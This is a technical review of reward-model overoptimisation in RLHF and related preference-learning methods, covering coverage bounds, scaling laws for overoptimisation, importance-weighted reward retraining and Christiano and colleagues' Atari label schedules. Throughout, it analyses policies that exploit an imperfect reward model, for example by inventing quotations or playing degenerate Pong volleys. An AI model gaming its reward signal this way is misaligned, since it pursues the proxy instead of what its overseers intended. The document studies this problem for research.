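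In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter gold model to label pairs from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, then trained reward models of three sizes on the labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two passes, while the smoothed version kept improving. A policy trained against the ordinary reward model started to lose gold reward within a few thousand steps, while one trained against the smoothed model kept gaining it. The comparison was reasonably fair because they used the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss for each method.

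But these experiments don't test the diagnosis. In real language data nearly every response appears only once, so no pair is compared a thousand times, and a network generalises between similar texts, which a table of options can't do. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that bias, as well as label noise, may contribute to overoptimisation. Their variant with the better asymptotic guarantee did worse in preliminary experiments and still overfitted. They suggest that asymptotic results may not reflect performance when there are few samples relative to parameters.

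### Coverage of all policies or only of nearby ones

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, ask how much coverage is needed when the reference policy, the starting point for training, wrote the responses in the dataset. They measure it by the ratio

probability under the new policy / probability under the reference policy

Global coverage means that this ratio stays below some constant for every response and every possible policy. For each response, there is a policy that always gives it, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1 divided by the constant. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible responses of ten tokens, so the constant is at least that large. Local coverage applies the same limit only to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

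Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while local coverage is enough for RLHF with a bounded reward model. In both cases the loss is at most a constant times the coverage ratio (global for DPO, local for RLHF) times the reward model's typical error on the training distribution.

DPO can fail because its loss involves only the responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.5 each and never gives response 3, and judges are indifferent between the first two. DPO treats β × log(new probability / reference probability) as a response's reward. If the new policy gives responses 1 and 2 with probability 0.01 each and response 3 with probability 0.98, the first two probabilities have fallen by the same factor, so their implied rewards are still equal. The DPO loss is therefore the same as at the start, even though the policy now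 nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged.

RLHF avoids this by sampling from the policy during training and applying the KL penalty to those samples. If the rewards lie between −R and R, the best policy under the penalty is at most 2R/β nats from the reference policy, because any further away the penalty would exceed the largest possible gain in reward. That limit can be loose, such as 100 nats when rewards lie between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1.

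A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small ratio either, as Song and colleagues point out. Raising the probability of the response in the worked example from 0.00001 to one half multiplies it by 50,000, but the KL divergence is only about 5 nats. So the theorem is useful only if the local coverage constant is reasonably small, which the KL penalty doesn't ensure.

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty can substitute for pessimism. Zhu and colleagues (2023) say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for the penalty, which they treat as a practical substitute when the reward model is a neural network. Song and colleagues conjecture that the penalty is too weak. They think RLHF with a KL penalty probably has no meaningful guarantee when the data cover only the best policy, whereas explicit pessimism does have one. But the explicit version in the work they cite is computationally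 intractable, so for now developers have to choose between a method with the stronger guarantee and one they can run.

The same analysis suggests a cheap improvement to DPO. Song and colleagues' method, Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), trains on the existing comparisons with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on fresh responses from the current policy. The penalty needs only the two models' probabilities for each response, so nobody has to label anything. They tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs per setting:

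| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 nats |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 nats |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 nats |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 nats |

The drop in KL divergence is clear at both sizes. The gain in win rate is convincing only for the larger model, because results at 1.4 billion parameters varied between runs by about 2.5 points. In a chat experiment, DPO lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the MT-Bench test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval, a second chat test, HyPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO.

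Fresh samples without labels can be used to measure how far the policy has moved, so that the penalty can limit the movement. They add no information about whether people like the new responses. Song and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO's win rate on the summaries was still below that of RLHF with a reward model. Labelling the fresh responses would add information about people's preferences, and theorists have proved a lower bound that separates such on-policy learning from learning on a fixed dataset.

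### Choosing which pairs to label

Developers with a limited labelling budget can improve coverage by choosing which responses to compare. In the linear analysis, Σ depends only on the features of the compared responses, not on the judges' answers, so a developer can compute the coverage term before paying for any labels. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the pair of responses whose feature difference z has the largest √(zᵀ Σ⁻¹ z). This is the pair whose reward difference the existing data determine least precisely.

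The rare response from the worked example appears in about 20 of 10,000 random pairs. If the developer instead puts it in 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs, its standard error falls from 0.45 to about 0.03. Matching that with random pairs would take about 250 times as many labels. But this leaves only 5,000 pairs for everything else, which raises the standard errors there by about 40%.

The response has to be generated before anyone can label it. Generating text costs much less than labelling it, so a developer could sample a million responses and expect about ten copies of one with a probability of 0.00001. Choosing which of the million to label is harder. Zhu and colleagues' rule selects responses with unusual features, but most such responses would never come from a sensible policy, so labels on them are wasted.

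*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies how to choose which pairs to compare when the agent can't collect new behaviour. It claims to be the first work to analyse how many preference labels this setting requires, both in theory and in experiments. Much of the earlier work it surveys chooses pairs by a fixed rule, either at random or by the model's uncertainty, and tries to improve the preference model or the policy training instead. The paper treats those improvements as complementary to its own, since a better way of choosing pairs could be combined with either.

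In the fully offline setting, choosing pairs well can make Σ more even across the stored behaviours, but it can't extend coverage to behaviours outside the store.

### Measuring coverage for a language model

Recent theoretical bounds still depend on coverage, including the 2026 bounds from Tang and colleagues and from Pukdee and colleagues. A developer has to quantify coverage to use such a bound.

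The policy and the reference model can both compute the probability of any response the policy writes, so the ratio is known exactly. A large sample also gives a good estimate of the KL divergence, the average log ratio. The largest ratio is harder to estimate because it may belong to a response that the sample missed. If the policy gives a response a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it one in a trillion, the ratio is a billion, but a thousand samples from the policy would miss that response 37% of the time.

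Likelihood ratios between exact texts also exaggerate the problem. Even the smallest KL divergence in Song and colleagues' experiment, 27 nats, means that a typical summary was about 500 billion times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy. A ratio that large makes the bounds above worthless. Yet the summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so for a full-length summary the shift was only about half a nat per token, and many of the summaries may have been close paraphrases of ones the reference model would write. Importance weighting has the same difficulty, because it reweights old comparisons by these ratios.

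Feature coverage is a more sensible measure. A developer can compute Σ from the reward model's last-layer features on the training pairs, then compute the coverage term for the current policy's responses, without new labels. A rising value is a useful warning, but a low value is weaker evidence of accuracy because the calculation assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. If the judges care about something that the features leave out, such as whether a quotation is genuine, the policy can start inventing quotations while the coverage term stays low. Only new labels on the policy's own responses would reveal that error.

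## A summarisation model trained against a frozen reward model

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation when training a policy against a frozen reward model, but human labels cost too much for anyone to measure carefully when it happens and how bad it gets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided that cost by using a gold reward model.

### The first measurements of overoptimisation

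The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to written instructions. Proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from up to 90,000 of these labels. A language model then optimised its responses against a proxy in one of two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning, here with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the language model itself.

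Either way, the gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

- d × (α − β × d) for best-of-n sampling
- d × (α − β × log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. α governs the early climb and β the later decline. The whole gain is gone by the time the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

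They explain the two constants by two kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy makes its score rise faster than the gold score but can't by itself make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift, for example when a proxy keeps rewarding longer answers after extra length has stopped helping.

In their runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

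### How many comparisons a proxy needs

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance on held-out pairs, and optimising against them raised the gold score only slightly. Beyond that number, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score. Christiano and colleagues used several hundred to several thousand labels per task, a range that includes this threshold, although clips of a simulated robot may be easier to learn from than text.

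The threshold may not be general. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies didn't reach it much sooner, and this finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI. They also found no clean formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

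σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about the others, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average. If p is 1, the limit is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Five hundred times as many labels therefore raise the ceiling by less than 40%.

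The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, plain log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. The data therefore establish that the gains grow slowly, but the exact curve is much less clear. A flat stretch below 2,000 comparisons would probably have made the fit poor, so the good fit is some evidence against a universal threshold.

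The formula also suggests a stopping rule, that K should grow no faster than log(pM). For 300,000 comparisons, that is at most about 13 nats. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted samples from the original model, without training a policy. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so 13 nats is not a sensible limit for PPO.

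### Why unlimited labels may not be enough

In all these experiments, more comparisons gave better results. Ackermann and colleagues argue that even unlimited comparisons from the first policy can leave the reward model wrong for a later policy.

Let L₁ be a reward model's average loss on pairs from the first policy, and let Lₜ be its average loss on pairs from the policy at a later step t. With unlimited labels from the first policy, training finds the parameters θ° that minimise L₁. The later policy needs the parameters θ* that minimise Lₜ. By definition,

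Lₜ(θ°) ≥ Lₜ(θ*)

and further labels from the first policy do nothing to close the gap, because θ° is already the best possible fit to them. The later policy then climbs the wrong reward, and its updates point in the wrong direction even if each one uses unlimited samples.

Ackermann and colleagues' proof depends on their assumption of misspecification, meaning that the human reward lies outside the model class. If the class contained the true reward, that reward would minimise the loss on every pair, and so would minimise any average over pairs, whichever policy generated them. Since a language model technically gives every response some probability, L₁ and Lₜ would then have the same minimiser, and the inequality would be an equality.

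A small example shows the failure. Suppose an action is a number a, with true reward 2a − a², and the reward model is a straight line, w × a. The true gap between two actions a and b is

(2a − a²) − (2b − b²) = (a − b) × (2 − a − b)

and the model's gap is w × (a − b). If both actions are close to some value c, the best w is therefore close to 2 − 2c. The first policy picks actions near 0, so the fitted slope is close to 2, and ten million more comparisons near 0 would only confirm it. A policy trained on this model keeps increasing a. At a = 1 the true reward reaches its maximum of 1, and the right slope is 0. At a = 2 the true reward is back to 0, and the right slope is −2, while the model predicts a reward of 4.

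Adding a term for a² puts the true reward in the model class and removes the inconsistency, but the practical problem may remain. If the first policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, a² hardly varies between them, so estimating its coefficient with a standard error of 0.1 takes about a million comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons the standard error is about 1, as large as the coefficient. A correctly specified model with poor coverage can therefore fail in the same way as a misspecified one, and a developer who sees the gold score fall can't tell from that alone whether misspecification or poor coverage is responsible.

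### Reweighting the old comparisons

Collecting new labels from the later policy would fix the fit, but Ackermann and colleagues want to avoid the expense. Their method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), reuses the old comparisons and gives more weight to those that the later policy would be more likely to produce. For a pair of responses A and B, the importance weight is

w = (new probability of A / old probability of A) × (new probability of B / old probability of B)

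The judge's choice doesn't appear in the weight w, because people's preferences between two texts don't depend on which policy wrote them. Multiplying each comparison's loss by w makes the expected loss over the old data equal to Lₜ. In the parabola example, comparisons with actions near 1 are rare in the old data but get large weights once the policy has moved there, and the fitted slope falls towards 0.

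Their Theorem 1 limits the error of the reweighted fit. If no weight exceeds W and no single comparison's loss exceeds C, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

Lₜ(fitted) − Lₜ(θ*) ≤ 4 × W × Rₙ + W × C × √(2 × ln(2/δ) / n)

Rₙ, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the model class can fit random labels on n comparisons. If the size of the network's parameters is limited, Rₙ goes to zero as n grows, so the reweighted estimate is consistent.

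Both terms are proportional to W. The second falls only as 1/√n, so keeping it fixed as W grows takes W² times as many comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues used about 278,000. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, C is about 2.1, and with δ = 0.05 the second term is about 0.011 × W. This is a strong guarantee at W = 1, but at W = 100 the term is 1.1, which is useless because a model that scores all responses equally has a loss of only 0.69 on every pair. Bringing the term back to 0.011 would take about 2.8 billion comparisons.

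Theorem 1 is a worst-case bound, but the weights cause problems in ordinary cases too. Suppose the first policy's actions are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the later policy's around 1 with the same standard deviation. The KL divergence between them is only 2 nats, whereas language-model policies commonly move tens of nats. Yet measured by effective sample size, 10,000 reweighted comparisons give only about as much precision as three unweighted ones, because a few pairs with both actions far to the right carry nearly all the weight.

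Theorem 1 covers how well the reward model fits the current policy's responses. The best policy may produce quite different responses, so Ackermann and colleagues do not claim that OCRM always finds it.

### The summarisation experiment

In the main test, Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They followed the usual order of training. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged the responses, and the proxy was the same size as the policy. The response that the gold model scored higher always won, as in most earlier gold-model experiments. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no finite reward gap makes the higher-reward response certain to win, so the proxy would have been misspecified even if it had been as large as the gold model.

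In theory, OCRM retrains the reward model after every policy update. That would take far too much computation, so the practical version works in stages of 100,000 generated responses. Between stages, three things change:

- The reward model trains again on the original comparisons, with weights for the latest policy.
- The KL penalty now measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one.
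- PPO's value network, which predicts the reward a response will get, starts afresh, as does the optimiser's record of past updates.

The gold model then compared each trained policy's summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. These are the win rates over three random seeds, each with its own starting model and comparisons:

| Method | Win rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 17.8% | 4.5 |
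| DPO | 43.7% | 0.7 |
| PPO | 62.9% | 2.7 |
| OCRM, two stages | 71.4% | 2.9 |
| OCRM, three stages | 73.6% | 1.7 |

PPO and three-stage OCRM both trained on 300,000 generated responses, so the 10.7-point gain did not come from longer training. The gain is also large compared with the variation between seeds. The extra reward-model training added about 19% to the running time.

The other results come from single runs. With Qwen 2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the win rate on summaries rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about three points for both models. The largest gain, from 47.3% to 75.4%, came with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but PPO had done much worse with that model than with the smaller Pythia, which suggests that the baseline was poorly tuned. With GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, in place of the gold model as the judge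 for both training and evaluation, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Ackermann and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons from 25,000 to 200,000. Two-stage OCRM outperformed PPO even with the smaller datasets, though DPO did better than both when data were scarce. Even the smallest dataset was more than ten times Gao and colleagues' threshold, so the experiment doesn't show how OCRM would do with a few thousand labels.

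### Where the gain came from

OCRM changes several things at once, so Ackermann and colleagues also tested some of the changes separately, with one seed:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with only the KL reference changed | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points between PPO and three-stage OCRM. This change uses no importance weights or new reward model, and the consistency proof does not apply to it. Ackermann and colleagues moved the reference because they expected the retrained reward model to be more accurate near the latest policy, but most of the gain appeared with the original reward model. In this run, then, the original penalty prevented improvements that the frozen reward model could already detect. Weakening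 the penalty alone also helped PPO, but not enough to match OCRM.

The remaining 4.2 points come from some combination of the retrained reward model, its weights, the resets and chance. Win rates vary between seeds by two or three points, so a difference of this size in a single run is not conclusive.

The weights can explain very little of it. Raw weights would have been unusable, since a pair whose log-probability has risen by 50 nats would get a weight of about 5 × 10²¹. Ackermann and colleagues raised every weight to the power 0.001, a standard technique called flattening, which reduces variance but adds some bias. The same pair then gets a weight of e^0.05, or about 1.05.

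The main experiments compressed the weights further by replacing the old probability in the ratio with a mixture of 90% of the old probability and 10% of the new, so that no ratio could exceed 10. After flattening, the largest possible weight is 10^0.001, or about 1.002. A pair that has become less likely by 50 nats gets a weight of about 0.95. The second reward model therefore trained on nearly the same loss as the first.

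Flattening also changes what the estimate converges to. With an exponent η, the reweighted data behave like samples from a blend of the two policies in which the new one has weight η on the logarithmic scale. In the parabola example, where the first policy is centred on 0 and the later one on 1, an exponent of 0.001 produces the fit for a policy centred on 0.001. The slope of that fit is about 1.998, but the correct slope is 0. Theorem 1's guarantee of consistency covers the raw weights but not the flattened ones.

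Ackermann and colleagues defend the exponent as roughly an average over tokens, since responses in the chatbot task have 106 tokens. But their exponent is at least five times too small for that. Averaging over one response would require an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, and averaging over both responses in a pair would require about 0.005.

If the weights caused the gain, larger exponents should have helped, at least until the variance became too great. In single runs with two stages, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. An exponent of 0.03 reweights the data substantially, giving a weight of 0.22 to a pair whose log-probability has fallen by 50 nats, but it did no better than 0.001. In theory, retraining the reward model as often as possible should also help, but more frequent retraining gave worse results. Ackermann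 and colleagues suspect that the cause was the value network, which is inaccurate after each reset.

The most informative run would have set the exponent to zero, giving every comparison the same weight while keeping the new KL reference, the resets and the second round of reward-model training. Such a run could plausibly do as well as OCRM. Over 100,000 responses, training has pushed the policy towards whatever the first reward model overrates. A second model trained on the same labels may make somewhat different mistakes, so it would no longer overrate some of those responses. Without this run, the language-model results can't show whether the weights contributed anything.

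An earlier toy experiment by Ackermann and colleagues gives better evidence for the weights. Each action was a point in a square, the true reward had many peaks, and the reward model had only four hidden units, far too few to represent that reward. They used raw weights. PPO with the original reward model improved and then got worse, while the corrected version came close to the best policy in three stages. The first policy's actions were spread over most of the square, so the old comparisons included many actions similar to those of later policies. Importance weighting works as the theorem predicts under those conditions, but a language model's first policy covers its later responses far less well.

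Other researchers have applied weights to DPO. Weighted Preference Optimization multiplies each comparison's loss by the new policy's probability of the responses, without dividing by the old policy's probability. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this weight is correct only if the old policy gave all responses equal probability. Weighted Preference Optimization still reached 47.0% on the summaries, compared with 43.7% for ordinary DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also applies importance weighting to the family of methods that includes DPO.

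### Adapting to responses that nobody has labelled

Importance weighting uses only responses from the old policy. A developer can generate as many responses as they want from the new policy, and two other methods train the reward model on these responses without anyone comparing them.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduces Domain Invariant Alignment for Language (DIAL), which aims to make the reward model's internal representations of unlabelled responses resemble those of labelled ones. A second output of the network, the critic, learns to tell the two groups apart by these representations. The rest of the network learns to make the critic fail while still predicting the labelled preferences. The critic is trained to estimate the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other. Unlike the ratios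 in importance weighting, this distance stays finite even when the two groups do not overlap. Wu and Choudhury bound the error on the unlabelled responses by the error on the labelled ones plus a multiple of the distance.

DIAL raised average accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0% using ten labelled comparisons from a safety dataset and 130,000 unlabelled examples. When the labels were in English and the test pairs in Korean, Thai or Chinese, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. DIAL helped much less when a model trained on short arguments had to score whole student essays. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, while training on labelled essays gave 0.86.

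These tests measured transfer between fixed collections of text. Transfer is harder when a policy is exploiting the reward model, because what made a response good in the old data may no longer make it good. In the parabola example, increasing the action raises the reward near 0 but lowers it near 2. Making actions near 2 look like actions near 0 would apply the slope of 2 where the correct slope is −2, and no unlabelled action could reveal the mistake.

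*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) presents Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), which retrains the reward model on the current policy's responses. One version uses these responses only to improve the reward model's internal representations, while the other generates synthetic preferences between them. In Ackermann and colleagues' implementation of the second version, the policy generates ten responses to each prompt, and another language model groups those that mean the same thing. If the largest group has at least four responses, one of them becomes the preferred response, and a response from another group becomes the rejected one.

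RLP with invented preferences treats agreement among the policy's own responses as a sign of quality. That's reasonable when mistakes are scattered and correct answers agree, but if the policy has learned to put the same flaw into most of its summaries, the invented labels will favour the flaw. In the summarisation test, which used three seeds, this method reached 57.1%, below PPO's 62.9%, and its standard deviation of 9.7 points was the largest of any method. Ackermann and colleagues found no public code for RLP and wrote their own version, so the original might do better.

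## Atari games with comparisons collected during training

Ackermann and colleagues tried to make old comparisons fit a policy that had since changed. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had addressed the same problem more directly by having people compare the policy's latest behaviour throughout training. In their Atari runs, they also deleted old labels, which undermines the usual convergence arguments.

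### Playing, judging and fitting at the same time

Each run lasted 50 million timesteps on one of seven games. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy with advantage actor-critic (A2C), which uses only the agent's latest behaviour and so needs no experience replay buffer. They preferred this type of method because it works well with a reward function that keeps changing. They also covered the on-screen score with a black rectangle and hid the ends of lives and games from the agent, so the comparisons were its only information about the goal.

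The policy, the judge and the reward model worked in parallel, without waiting for each other. Before the policy started to learn, the judge compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy, and the reward model made 200 passes over the answers. Otherwise the policy might have learned something irreversibly bad from an untrained reward model. After T frames of training, the judge answered questions at a rate roughly proportional to

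5 million / (T + 5 million)

The rate therefore halved over the first 5 million frames and fell to a tenth of its initial value by 45 million. Christiano and colleagues wanted a good reward model from the start, but also enough later labels for it to adapt as the agent reached new situations. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) also uses a falling rate, and adds that longer gaps give the agent time to adapt to each new reward model, which makes its next clips more informative.

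The Atari clips were 25 timesteps long, or 1.7 seconds. On the robot tasks, longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation. Clip length still seems to matter. In the query experiments of *LEMUR* (2026), a method for agents with several objectives, clip length had more effect than the choice of pairs.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

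The system trained three reward models and rewarded the policy with the average of their scores. Each model learned from its own random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement. Such a sample leaves out about 37% of the comparisons, and each model's validation set was about that size.

To choose which pairs of clips to show the judge, the system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winners, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the three models give clip A a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, the judge's answer will help resolve the disagreement. If all three give it 50%, there is no disagreement to resolve, and an answer is probably less useful.

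Disagreement among the reward predictors is a crude measure of how useful a comparison will be, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, and on some tasks selecting pairs this way did worse than choosing them at random. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for systems that pick clips from a large store of past behaviour. In a small navigation task, the clips with the most disagreement usually lay outside the region that the current policy visited. Labels on them may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little for the policy. This explanation fits the Atari runs less well, because A2C has no such store.

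Selecting pairs by disagreement has worked better with language models than it did in Atari. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gave a reward model 100 small additional output networks. For each prompt, the current policy wrote 16 responses, and the judge compared the two whose predicted outcome varied most across the 100 networks. This clearly beat picking two of the 16 at random. The larger ensemble may explain the difference from the Atari result, as may the fact that the current policy wrote all the candidates. *UBP2* (2026), a method for control tasks, selects pairs by adding the average predicted preference to the disagreement.

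### Human and synthetic judges

The contractors played each game for five minutes before judging, and took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 labels at about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They also ran each game with synthetic labels, which always favored the clip with the higher game reward and marked equal rewards as a tie.

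| Game | Synthetic labels compared with training on the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close, even with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Eventually close, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never equal, but much improved |
| Enduro | Hard to learn, as it was with the true reward |

With 5,500 human labels, the agent did about as well as with 5,500 synthetic ones on most games, or slightly worse. It often did about as well as with 3,300 synthetic labels. Each human result comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of three. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were less effective because people made mistakes, contractors disagreed with each other, and labels arrived in bursts, which concentrated them on a narrow range of situations. A burst does more harm when the label buffer has a size limit, because it also pushes out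 older labels on other situations.

On Q*bert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a driving game, training on human labels worked better than training the same algorithm on the true reward. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the game's reward gives it little to learn from. The human judges also rewarded progress towards overtaking.

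The simulated robot tasks required far fewer comparisons than the Atari games. With 700 human comparisons, the agent did nearly as well across eight tasks as an agent trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 synthetic comparisons it did slightly better than that agent. With 900 comparisons, it also learned to make a one-legged robot do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function.

The results on Enduro and the robots show that the game score is an imperfect test of a convergence theorem, because the theorems are about how closely the reward model matches the judge's reward. When an agent trained on the learned reward outscores one trained on the true reward, the learned reward is probably easier to learn from, but not necessarily more accurate.

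### When all the comparisons came first

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all of the judge's labels at the beginning of training. They used 5,000 synthetic labels per game, compared with 5,500 in the ordinary runs, and averaged the results of three runs. The agents performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

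The paper reports the scores only as learning curves. In Pong, a policy that neither wins nor loses points scores about zero, and a perfect game scores 21.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, because the agent encountered different situations as it learned. In Pong, this probably happened because an untrained policy misses almost every ball, so its clips show many points lost and hardly any won. The reward model can learn from these clips that losing a point is bad, but it has almost no evidence about winning one.

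This looks like a failure of coverage, not realizability. The reward model received four frames at a time, which should be enough to show the ball passing a paddle, and it learned Pong well when labels were collected during training.

The number of labels can't explain the result either, since 3,300 labels spread over training were enough for Pong and 5,000 early ones were not. Human error can't explain it, because the judge was synthetic in both cases. The experiment therefore isolates the timing of the labels fairly well. Later labels could help by covering situations that the early policy never reached and by correcting mistakes in the reward model that the policy has started to exploit. The early-labels runs lacked both benefits, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one matters.

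The experiment also compares only two extremes, so it doesn't show how recent the labels have to be, or whether labels from a half-trained policy would have been enough. The other ablations removed the disagreement rule, the ensemble, part of the regularisation or the comparisons themselves, and none changed the size of the label buffer.

### What a limit of 3,000 labels does

In the main text of their paper, Christiano and colleagues describe fitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. They mention only in the appendix that they limited the training set to 3,000 labels for Atari, to keep enough weight on new labels. They trained the reward model on these labels in a continuous loop.

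We can estimate roughly how much this discarded from the labelling schedule, assuming that the 5,500 labels include the first 500, the rate falls smoothly, and a frame counts as a timestep. The buffer is then full after about 12 million timesteps. By the end it has lost 2,500 labels, all from the first 8 million timesteps. The judge answered most questions early on, so the remaining 3,000 labels are not especially recent, and half of them are from before timestep 22 million.

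The limit therefore had a modest drawback and a modest benefit in these runs. If all labels are equally informative, using 3,000 instead of 5,500 raises the standard errors by about 35%. It also raises the share of labels from the last 5 million timesteps from about 4% of the buffer to about 7%. In the runs with 3,300 labels, the limit removed only 300, all of them comparisons of an untrained policy.

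The loss of precision would grow with the number of labels. With 300,000 labels, the standard errors would be ten times as large as without the limit. In the linear example from the first section, the square root in the error bound is 0.13 for 3,000 comparisons, and under the limit it would stay at 0.13 even if the judge answered another million questions.

Once the policy stops visiting a situation, the buffer also loses every comparison involving it within 3,000 further labels. In a theorem about a fixed distribution, by contrast, the number of comparisons keeps growing in every region the distribution covers.

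Deleting data doesn't by itself prevent convergence. A running average can be updated without storing past observations, and it still converges if each new observation gets a smaller weight than the last. A reward model could similarly retain information from deleted labels in its parameters. But the Atari reward model typically processed one label for every ten timesteps, or about 5 million over a run, counting repeats. That is nearly 1,700 passes over a full buffer, so the fit probably depends mostly on the labels still in it.

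The error may therefore level off above zero, perhaps at an acceptable value, as seems to have happened in Pong. Unlimited labels were also not possible in practice under this schedule, because the first 5,000 labels after the start took 50 million timesteps and the next 5,000 would have taken another 550 million.

### When deleting labels helps

A reward model that can't represent the true reward may do better without its old labels. In the earlier parabola example, the straight-line reward model should have a slope of 2 for actions near 0 and 0 for actions near 1, where the true reward is highest. If the policy has moved from near 0 to near 1, and half the labels come from each region, a line fitted to all the labels has a slope of about 1, so the policy overshoots 1. A line fitted only to the newer half has a slope of about 0, so the policy stays where it is.

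The Atari reward model was small, with four convolutional layers of 16 filters each and one layer of 64 units. It may well have been unable to fit early and late play with equal accuracy, in which case the limit could have helped.

The drawback is that the reward model can forget what it learned from older comparisons. The line fitted near 1 gives action 0 the same reward as action 1, although action 0 is a full point worse. Similarly, a Pong policy that returns every ball produces no clips of lost points. Once the old clips have left the buffer, the reward model may stop penalising lost points, and the policy could start losing them again. New labels would correct this, but slowly, because by the end of a run the judge answered only about 38 questions per million timesteps.

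If the reward model can represent the true reward, deleting old labels only loses information, because those labels are still correct even though they have become less relevant to the policy.

### Later evidence on the age of labels

*Policy as Data* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of buffer size. Its robot-control method keeps the newest labels in a fixed-size buffer and adds 1,024 each round. On five tasks, with ten runs per setting, keeping only the current round's labels was never best. A larger buffer helped a lot on one task and moderately on another, and made little difference on the other three once it held more than one round. Performance did not rise steadily with size, which fits a trade-off between averaging out noise and using outdated labels. But these labels are a network's estimates of how much an action improves on the current policy. They can become wrong as the policy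 changes, so old ones should do more harm than old human preferences.

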